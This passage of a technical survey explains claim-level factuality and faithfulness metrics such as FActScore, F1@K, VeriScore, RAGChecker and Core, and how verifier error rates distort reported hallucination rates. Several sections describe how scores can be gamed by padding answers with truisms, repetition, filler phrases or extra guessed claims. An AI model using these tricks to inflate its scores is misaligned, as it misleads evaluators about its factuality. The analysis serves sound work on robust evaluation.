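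Min and colleagues tested the metric on biographies because these contain specific, checkable statements. Human graders gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. O'Connor (2025) notes in the course slides *Factuality* that scores have since risen a great deal.

FActScore can reject a true claim because Wikipedia omits it, especially when the claim is about a person with a short page. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found 7 that a grader could reject only after reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention them. One of the 7 was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities.

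FActScore also measures only precision. The official code, released by Min (2023), includes results for two open models of the same size, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B. Their FActScores were 47.7% and 46.6%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 51. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the abstention rate next to the score.

The code has a length penalty that the paper's definition lacks. It multiplies *f*(*y*) by 1 if the response has more than 10 claims, and otherwise by

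exp(1 − 10/*n*)

The penalty factor is 0.37 for five claims, 0.097 for three and 0.018 for two. Answers 1 and 2 are fully true, but the penalty would reduce their scores to 0.018 and 0.097. The penalty suits biographies, where a response of under two sentences is suspicious, but makes no sense for short factual questions. Users can turn the penalty off, so a reader comparing two published FActScores needs to know whether each includes it.

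Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, applied the same average to retrieval systems. Their faithfulness score is

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

where *S* is the set of statements in the answer and *V* is the subset that a language model judges to follow from the supplied context. RAGAS never consults the outside world, so it measures faithfulness. The splitting prompt includes the question, which lets the model turn a bare "2014" into a full statement.

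To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 recent Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without any context. In 95% of cases, RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators considered more faithful. The same model agreed with the annotators in 72% of cases when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 54% when asked to choose between the two directly, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Splitting answers into claims evidently helped, but the comparison was easy because ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair without seeing the page. The test doesn't show that RAGAS can distinguish an answer with one unsupported claim from an answer with none.

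### F1@K: adding a target length

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. Like FActScore, it measures factuality. It uses FActScore's prompt to split an answer into claims, rewrites claims that contain vague references, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest against Google Search results.

Its main addition to the arithmetic is F1@K, which rewards an answer for making enough supported claims. Let *S* now be the number of supported claims, *n* the number of all claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer:

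- Precision: *P* = *S* / *n*
- Recall: *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

Suppose an answer has 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims, and *K* is 64. Precision is 20/25 = 0.80, recall is 20/64 = 0.31, and F1@K is 0.45.

This "recall" compares the number of supported claims with a target of 64 and doesn't check whether the answer includes the claims it should, so 64 supported but trivial claims are enough for full recall.

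The formula also rewards guessing. As long as *S* is below *K*, it simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is above *S* / (*n* + *K*), which is half the current F1@K. In the example, that threshold is 22%. If the model adds 40 claims and 12 of them are supported, precision falls from 0.80 to 0.49, but F1@K rises from 0.45 to 0.50. A system trained to maximize F1@K would therefore learn to include many claims that are probably unsupported until it reaches *K* supported claims, after which only higher precision raises the score.

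Papers choose *K* differently. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the median number of claims across all the models' responses in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is usually lower. If the medians are 40 claims and 30 supported claims, an answer with exactly those counts scores 0.75 under the first rule and 0.86 under the second. Since *K* depends on which models are in the comparison, adding a few models with long responses can also lower every other model's score.

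### VeriScore: only claims that someone could check

FActScore and SAFE assume that everything in an answer is checkable. That is roughly true of a biography, but explanations and advice also contain opinions, hypothetical cases and comparisons. Song and colleagues cite a sentence that likens the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. If the splitter extracts that comparison as a claim, the model's score will drop even though the sentence contains no factual error.

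VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The splitter reads one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns. FActScore's splitter can't do this, and produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, takes up to ten results, and counts the claim as supported only if they support every part of it. It averages F1@K over the prompts in a domain. VeriScore measures factuality, and an answer of "I don't know" gets 0.

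Three annotators compared the two splitters and preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. To save money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove pointless claims but, they report, also removes good ones. The result shows that VeriScore's splitter does its intended job, but not how much better it makes the final scores.

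### RAGChecker: whose mistake was it?

A retrieval system may score low because of its search component or because of the model that wrote the answer. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu et al., 2024) distinguishes the two causes by splitting both the answer and the reference answer into claims and checking each set against the other and against the retrieved passages.

Comparing answer and reference gives claim-level precision, recall and F1, which measure correctness. For the retriever, *claim recall* is the share of reference claims that the retrieved passages support, and *context precision* is the share of passages that support at least one reference claim. The measures for the answering model are:

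- *Faithfulness*: the share of the answer's claims that the passages support.
- *Self-knowledge*: the share that are correct but have no support in the passages.
- *Hallucination*: the share that are incorrect and have no support in the passages.
- *Noise sensitivity*: the share that are incorrect but do have support in the passages. Ru and colleagues report it separately for relevant and irrelevant passages.
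- *Context utilization*: of the reference claims that the passages support, the share that the answer includes.

Faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination always add up to 1. In that order, the scores are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for Answer 2, and 1/2, 0 and 1/2 for Answer 3. Answer 1 has a recall of only 2/3, but its context utilization is 1 and the retriever's claim recall is 2/3, so the year is missing because the retriever didn't return it. In the earlier example about Google's founding, an answer of 2001 would count as noise sensitivity, because the model would have copied the error from its source.

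"Incorrect" here means absent from the reference answer. If a passage mentioned the Giants' 1954 title and the model repeated it, RAGChecker would count a true and faithful claim as noise. Context precision can similarly misjudge passages when a question takes several steps. If each triple counts as a passage, the metric treats the one linking Lou Seal to the Giants as irrelevant because it supports no reference claim about a winning year, even though it is needed to answer the question.

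Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains. Better retrieval also brought in more noise, and the faithful open models tended to rely on their context indiscriminately. RAGChecker's scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of answers significantly better than those of RAGAS and other frameworks. But the annotators judged correctness, completeness and overall quality, so the result supports RAGChecker's comparison with the reference answer more than its faithfulness score.

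### Several hallucination rates from one set of labels

Two recent papers define the claim-level hallucination rate differently, and neither defines it as 1 minus the support score. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) evaluates systems that retrieve images as well as text, and *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) evaluates medical answers. Both sort claims into entailment, neutral and contradiction, and both define faithfulness as the entailed share. *MRAG-Suite* defines the hallucination rate as the neutral share, meaning claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, while *MedRAGChecker* defines it as the contradicted share.

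Applied to the Lou Seal answers, with the triples as evidence, the definitions give:

| | Answer | 1 − support score | *MRAG-Suite* | *MedRAGChecker* | RAGChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2010 and 2012." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "2010, 2012 and 2014." | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | "2011 and 2010." | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | "The team did not win in 2010; it won in 2011." | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

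The reply "The team did not win in 2010 or 2012" makes two claims, and the source contradicts both. Its hallucination rate is 0% under the *MRAG-Suite* definition, which counts unsupported claims but not contradicted ones, and 100% under the *MedRAGChecker* definition, which counts only contradicted ones. The *MRAG-Suite* definition is hard to defend as a measure of hallucination, since a system could lower its rate by replacing unsupported claims with contradictions. The *MedRAGChecker* definition suits settings where contradicting the evidence is the most dangerous error, but it doesn't penalize invented claims about matters the evidence doesn't cover.

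Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model responses with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42.2%. The hallucination rate is therefore 2.8% if only contradicted claims count, 42.2% if only inconclusive claims count, and 45% if both count. VeriScore counts both as unsupported, but 45% should not be read as the share of false claims, because the search results were inconclusive for most of the claims in that group.

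The definition can also reverse a ranking. *MedRAGChecker* compares three medical models by using GPT-4.1 to check their claims against retrieved text. The last column is the remainder, assuming the two published shares cover the same claims.

| Model | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 68.1% | 21.8% | 10.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 70.2% | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 58.2% | 20.6% | 21.2% |

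Med-Qwen2-7B hallucinates most if the rate counts contradictions, and least if it counts neutral claims.

### Truisms and repetition

The easiest way to raise a support score is to make claims nobody could dispute. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show an ordinary model-written biography of the footballer Adil Rami that scored 81.5%. They then asked for a text that repeated something obviously true about him in different words, and got one that kept restating that he plays football professionally. Writing "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score in the same way.

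FActScore's length penalty does not prevent padding, because an answer with eleven truisms escapes it. A faithfulness score is just as easy to inflate. Suppose Answer 3 began, "The Giants' mascot is Lou Seal. Lou Seal is a mascot. The Giants have a mascot." The triples support all three additions, so the score would rise from 1/2 to 4/5, above Answer 2's, although the reply is no better. This matters because researchers now train models to score well on FActScore and similar measures.

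Core is a filter that sits between splitting and verification. It chooses which claims will count:

1. The user or a language model lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous".
2. An entailment model estimates the probability *p* of each claim given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *p*. A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 weighs 3.
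3. An optimizer picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim entails another. A set proportion of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, in case the splitter invented something.
4. The verifier checks only the chosen claims. In the experiments, Core also discarded any claim that the obvious statements already entail.

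In the padded version of Answer 3, Core would keep at most one of the nested mascot claims, giving a score of 2/3. If the user listed the mascot as an obvious fact because the question reveals it, the score would return to 1/2.

The weights also lower the scores of answers that cover every possibility. If a reply states that a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter may produce the combined claim and its two halves. Only one of these three claims is true, which still gives the reply a score of 1/3. Core selects the combined claim over its halves because it is far less probable, so the reply scores 0.

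Jiang and colleagues tested the filter by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies full of truisms or repetition. The scores below are percentages.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, truisms | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, truisms | 82.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.35 |

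With the Core filter, every degenerate text scores below an ordinary Mistral biography. Without it, some GPT-2 text appears far more factual than that biography. GPT-2's repetitive texts scored poorly even without the filter, probably because a model needs to know something true about a person before it can repeat it.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies with false ones and then added sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

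Core had the same effect with SAFE and in other domains, though it can lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Nobody graded these answers by hand, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was justified. Scores computed with Core are not comparable to scores computed without it.

Very short answers are a less reliable trick than one might expect. Min and colleagues found that errors became more common later in a biography, which suggests that stopping early should raise precision. But when *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trained a model to prefer its shortest responses, the model made very few claims and still did poorly on FActScore precision. (The code's length penalty could explain part of this if it was switched on.)

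### How finely to split

Support scores give every claim equal weight, so an error's effect on the score depends on how the answer is split into claims. Suppose an answer states that Michael Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968, but the mission flew in 1969. The score is 0 if the splitter leaves the sentence whole, and 3/4 if it produces four nested claims: he was a pilot, he was a command module pilot, he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1968.

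Song and colleagues found such nesting in SAFE's output. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number."

Splitting a sentence too finely can also lose its point. One of their examples is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A splitter could extract the easily verified fact that Johnson was impeached but miss the disputable part, which is the link between his case and later practice.

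Jiang and colleagues compared two splitting prompts with the same verifier. For ordinary biographies by Mistral, the average score was almost the same with FActScore's prompt (54.0%) as with one designed to produce smaller claims (53.9%). For the truisms it fell from 83.0% to 75.9%, and for GPT-2's repetitive texts it rose from 35.4% to 40.5%. The choice of splitter seems to matter most when models write in unusual styles, which is also when comparing those models is most likely to be unfair.

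### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims separately can miss errors, because claims that are each supported can combine into a false answer. Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a common case in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked models to write biographies for names shared by several people on Wikipedia, and supplied five retrieved passages that could describe different people with that name. A Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the FActScore is 100%, even though no such person existed.

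RAGAS can fail in the same way, because each claim also has support somewhere in the supplied passages. The remedy that Chiang and Lee propose, D-FActScore, changes which evidence counts:

1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia entry that best fits each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that entry alone.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total, as before.

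A biography of the explorer John Hemming included one namesake's school and another's physics degree, and its score fell from 100% to 71%. When people applied the method to biographies by three models, scores were between 8% and 16% below FActScore. Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names on purpose, so the drop would be smaller for ordinary requests.

D-FActScore doesn't detect misleading omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that calls her queen and describes how she lost her place in the succession, but never explains how she regained it. Almost every claim in the biography is true, so it scores high on a measure of precision.

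### Cheaper and more robust versions

Claim-level scoring is slow and expensive because every answer produces dozens of claims, and each needs its own search and verdict. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human grading. Song and colleagues report that SAFE took 35 minutes to check 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4. They fine-tuned open models to do VeriScore's splitting and verification for free, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds a faster measure on VeriScore. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) does something similar for faithfulness, dividing the number of statements that pass by the number that pass or fail. Some papers still use expensive verifiers. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, ran VeriScore with GPT-5.

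The scores depend on which models split the answer into claims and verify them. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models, using Olmo for splitting and Gemma for verification. It scored GPT-4 biographies at 50.1%, while the two original configurations had scored the same biographies at 73.1% and 59.9%. Those two configurations used the same splitter, so the 13-point difference between them comes from the verifier alone.

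Across ten models, the open version's scores correlated above 0.99 with both originals. The ranking stayed nearly the same, although Lage and Ostermann conclude that it did not change. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 1.5 points in one original configuration and by 3.6 in the open version, but trailed it by 0.5 in the other original. Correlations can be almost perfect even when models with close scores swap ranks, because the ten models' scores varied widely, from 17% to 73% in the first configuration. Claim-level scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same splitter, verifier and evidence.

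*MedRAGChecker* is a recent attempt to make the method cheaper and safer. Ji, Kwak and colleagues trained three small models to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, which cut the cost per claim from 2 cents to 0.04 cents and the time from 2.1 seconds to 0.3. Combined, the small models matched 87.4% of GPT-4.1's labels, but their F1 was only 41.3% for contradictions, the only claims that count towards the paper's hallucination rate.

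They also added a medical knowledge graph as a second check. For the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, the text verifier gave a 0.93 probability of support, because the retrieved passage didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous complication. The graph's plausibility score was 0.05, which lowered the combined probability to 0.18. But with a graph that covered only 63% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims, the hallucination rate that the small models measured for Meditron3-8B rose from 14.6% to 27.3%, which the paper attributes to false contradictions from the incomplete graph. The rate was 13.5% with a graph that covered 94% of the pairs and a rule that used the graph's score only when it differed strongly from a confident score from the text verifier.

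The graph makes the verdict on aspirin safer for patients, but it also makes the score partly a measure of factuality, by the definitions used here. The answering model was not given the graph, and the passage it was given appeared to support the claim. *MedRAGChecker* still calls the result faithfulness.

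## How reliable the verifiers are

Changing only the verifier moved GPT-4's FActScore by 13 points, so reliable verdicts matter as much as the formula that averages them. Most automatic verifiers are either small models trained to recognize entailment or general language models prompted to act as judges.

### From a source and a claim to a verdict

A trained entailment model reads the source and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1. A program labels the claim supported if the number passes a threshold, usually 0.5. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe several such models:

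- *SummaC* pairs sentences from the document with sentences from the summary, scores each pair with an entailment classifier, and combines the scores.
- *AlignScore* compares the claim with one chunk of the document at a time. Its developers trained it on several tasks that involve comparing the meaning of two texts.
- *MiniCheck* learned from artificial examples of unsupported claims, which its developers produced with GPT-4 because human-labelled examples are scarce. A later version, Bespoke-MiniCheck, has 7 billion parameters.
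- *HHEM*, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that builds retrieval systems. The open version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth, a dataset described below, and keeps most other details confidential.

Some of these models can read only a few hundred words at once. For a longer source, the program splits the text into chunks, scores the claim against each one, and keeps the highest score. This works only if a single chunk contains all the evidence. The claim "The team whose mascot is Lou Seal won the World Series in 2010" depends on two facts, that Lou Seal is the Giants' mascot and that the Giants won in 2010. If these facts fall into different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim on its own.

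A judge model receives the source, the answer and instructions. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven sets of instructions for judging answers about long documents. One has the judge decide whether the whole response is accurate according to the evidence. Another has it label each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and copy out the relevant excerpt. The response passes only if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory.

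A verifier's instructions can affect its reliability more than the choice of model. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the responses that people had marked inaccurate when it used a template borrowed from a short-answer benchmark, but 32% when it used the sentence-by-sentence instructions.

### Testing verifiers against human labels

Plain accuracy would have favoured the worse of those two prompts. It agreed with the human labels on 84% of responses, compared with 81% for the better prompt, because most of the responses were accurate and it accepted nearly everything. Researchers therefore use *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. Let the *catch rate* be the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, and the *false-alarm rate* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. Then:

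Balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. On this measure, the two prompts score 50% and 75%.

The labels come from a few collections. *RAGTruth* (2024) has nearly 18,000 answers written from retrieved material, in which annotators marked the unsupported words. The answers include summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured data. Six models wrote them, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 (*LUMINA*, 2025). *LLM-AggreFact* combines RAGTruth with ten other datasets and has 29,320 test claims. Its leaderboard takes an unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets, so the 358 claims in the smallest dataset count as much as the 16,371 from RAGTruth.

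*FaithBench* (2024) contains 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. Its developers deliberately made it difficult by choosing articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, and they found that detectors were right only about half the time.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best average on LLM-AggreFact was about 79.5% in mid-November 2026. The paper's own system, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, and a single model called nimble-v4-max scored 79.45%. The 95% interval for the combined system runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the two are effectively tied. Progress has been slow. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) had already measured 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, although on the benchmark's validation set, and *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model.

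The average combines very different scores from individual datasets. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one dataset but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, where no leading system scored above 60.6%. This may be partly due to the labels, because human annotators and verifiers did not always have the same information.

Tamber and colleagues compared verifiers on four sets of summaries. The table shows each verifier's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it gave one verdict per summary. AggreFact-SOTA contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, and the TofuEval set contains summaries of meetings.

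| Verifier | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

The smaller trained models do much worse on summaries by newer models than on the old ones. (HHEM's FaithBench score is unfairly low, because it was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles went in.)

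Some of the errors are arguable, since people also have trouble with these labels. FaithBench's annotators could call a summary consistent, unwanted (contradicted or unsupported), benign (absent from the article but true) or questionable. The year 2014 in Answer 2 would be benign. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose, which made 151 of the 750 summaries benign or questionable. The share of hallucinated summaries is 53% if only the unwanted ones count, 62% if the questionable ones also count, and 73% if the benign ones do too. Unclear cases are probably less common in ordinary summaries, since FaithBench consists of summaries chosen for their difficulty.

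### Similar scores, different verdicts

Two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy and still make different mistakes. Godbole and Jia examined five verifiers (GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo as judges, and three versions of MiniCheck) on LLM-AggreFact, which they counted as 14 datasets by splitting RAGTruth into its four parts. Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4-turbo had similar average balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged were flagged by both. A developer who reads the flagged claims to diagnose a system's errors could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the verifier.

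Verifiers with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On TofuEval's interview summaries, all five verifiers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims for every summarization system, by up to 12.9 points, while the two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. The errors grew when one unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, with GPT-4-turbo's largest underestimate reaching 29.8 points.

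The verifiers were somewhat more reliable at ranking systems. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they showed. No verifier ranked a significantly worse system above a better one. However, each dataset had at most six systems, and the human labels showed no significant difference within most pairs.

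Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They applied six groups of metrics, ranging from word overlap to a GPT-4 judge and an ensemble, to four datasets and 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Most metrics correlated weakly with one another. A classifier called Critic, trained on dialogue, agreed well with human labels on one dialogue dataset (a weighted F1 of 0.83) but did worse than chance on another (0.49). GPT-4 had the best average, 0.74, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84.

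They also found that skewed labels hid two useless metrics. On two sets of dialogues, a consistency score and a similarity score seemed to agree with the better metrics most of the time, but only because both scores classified every response as a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations.

The 37 models' answers can't show which metric is right, because those answers had no human labels. The human labels were for existing responses in two of the datasets, and the models answered prompts from the other two. The results do show that the metrics disagree about whether larger models hallucinate less, since only the scores assigned by GPT-4 improved consistently with model size.

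### How errors change a reported rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 50 (5%) of them unsupported, and the verifier has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The verifier flags 40 of the 50 unsupported claims and 95 of the 950 supported ones. The reported rate of unsupported claims is then 135 in 1,000, or 13.5%, and 70% of the flags are wrong. This verifier has a balanced accuracy of 85%, higher than any system's average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

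In general, let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The reported rate *r* is then

*r* = *cu* + *f*(1 − *u*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*u*

Solving for *u* gives the correction:

*u* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the 1978 paper that used it to correct results from imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, for failure rates.

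Under the first formula, even a perfect system gets a reported rate of *f*. The reported rate is too high when *u* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *c*), which is one third in the example, and too low when *u* is above it. A verifier therefore tends to make good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. The reported gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by *c* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, a true difference of 10 points appears as about 6.

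According to Hobbs and Hinson, two of the three models inside GauntletScore each catch about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 11% of supported ones. At those rates, either model would flag 13.8% of claims from a system where 5% are unsupported, and 16.6% from a system where 10% are.

### When the correction fails

The correction needs values for *c* and *f*, which come from a sample of claims that people have labelled. If the sample has *m*₁ unsupported and *m*₂ supported claims, and the verifier then checks *n* new ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

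√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *u*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *u*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₂] / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, with 100 labelled claims of each kind and a very large *n*, the 95% interval is 5% plus or minus 8 points. The corrected rate is almost useless, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 13%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-alarm rate, because most claims are supported. Labelling 1,000 supported claims instead of 100 narrows the interval to plus or minus 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first to decide how many claims of each kind to label.

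The correction also becomes unreliable when the verifier is weak. As *c* approaches *f*, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the verifier in the example had flagged only 8% of claims, the corrected rate would be −3%.

When a verifier flags nothing, the formula returns zero for any catch rate above zero, so a judge that misses almost every failure can make a system look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges of customer-transaction agents, concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked independently. It also warns that a catch rate measured over types of failure can't correct a failure rate measured over individual conversation turns, because the units differ. For the same reason, a catch rate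 for whole answers can't correct a failure rate for claims.

The most serious problem is that *c* and *f* may differ between systems. Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 5% but paraphrases its source more, which raises the verifier's false-alarm rate to 15%. The reported rate is then 18.25%. Correcting it with the first system's false-alarm rate gives 11.8%, so the second system appears more than twice as bad as the first.

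Lee and colleagues argue that the correction stays valid when the test claims differ from the labelled ones, as long as the verdict depends only on whether a claim is actually right. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that assumption with judges that graded two open models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, *c* − *f* for one judge was 0.38 with Qwen's answers and 0.09 with Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. These judges graded correctness rather than faithfulness, but the formula is the same.

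Godbole and Jia tested the correction on faithfulness. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck's error rates on one system's claims in RAGTruth and used them to correct the rates it gave for the other five systems. They repeated this using each of the six systems in turn to measure the error rates. The table shows the average distance from the human-labelled rate, in percentage points.

| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | With correction | Tuned threshold |
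|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Structured data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimates worse in three of the four parts. It performed worst when the labelled claims came from the best system, which had made too few unsupported claims to give a good estimate of the catch rate. A simpler remedy, shown in the last column, is to move the verifier's threshold until the reported rate matches the human rate on the labelled claims. This improved the estimates in all four parts, but it requires a verifier that returns a score. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse in all four parts.

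Labelling some claims from every system under comparison is safer than using one shared correction. PPI++, a method that uses these labels, did well in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust for differences between that sample and the rest. Labelling claims from each new system adds to the cost.

### Word overlap, filler and distant evidence

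A verifier's error rates differ between systems partly because they depend on how claims are worded. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. The verifiers missed many more errors in claims that reused much of the source's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims of this kind. For example, "The San Francisco Giants won the 2014 World Series" differs from a supported claim about 2012 by one digit. The verifiers more often rejected supported claims when the wording was new.

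Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They treated summaries as easy if the classifier was confidently right about them and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT-4o-mini judge, did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones, and the older metrics dropped most. Part of the drop may come from bad labels, because a simple case that humans mislabeled would also count as hard.

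Ramprasad and Wallace next tested the metrics on summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. A good metric should score the corrected version higher and hardly change its score after harmless rewording. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval, another trained model, were too sensitive to harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered the score when a rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". Under most of the metrics, though not the GPT-4o-mini judge, adding a random sentence from the source to a flawed summary also raised its score, often by as much as fixing the error did.

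Filler also raised scores. Ramprasad and Wallace chose the phrase "the document discusses" from those common in high-scoring summaries. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, that phrase alone scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did and often more than the difference between summaries by large and small models. In one example, which they chose for its effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

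That score would still fail at the usual threshold of 0.5. Filler therefore matters most for studies that average raw scores and for claims already near the threshold. Filler barely affected the GPT-4o-mini judge.

Verifiers that read a document in chunks also have trouble with evidence that is spread across it. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks. When no single chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with its document, chunking changed over 10% of the verdicts to "unsupported" in 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. A system that combines facts from different parts of a long document can therefore score lower than one that paraphrases a single paragraph.

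### How well strong judges agree with people

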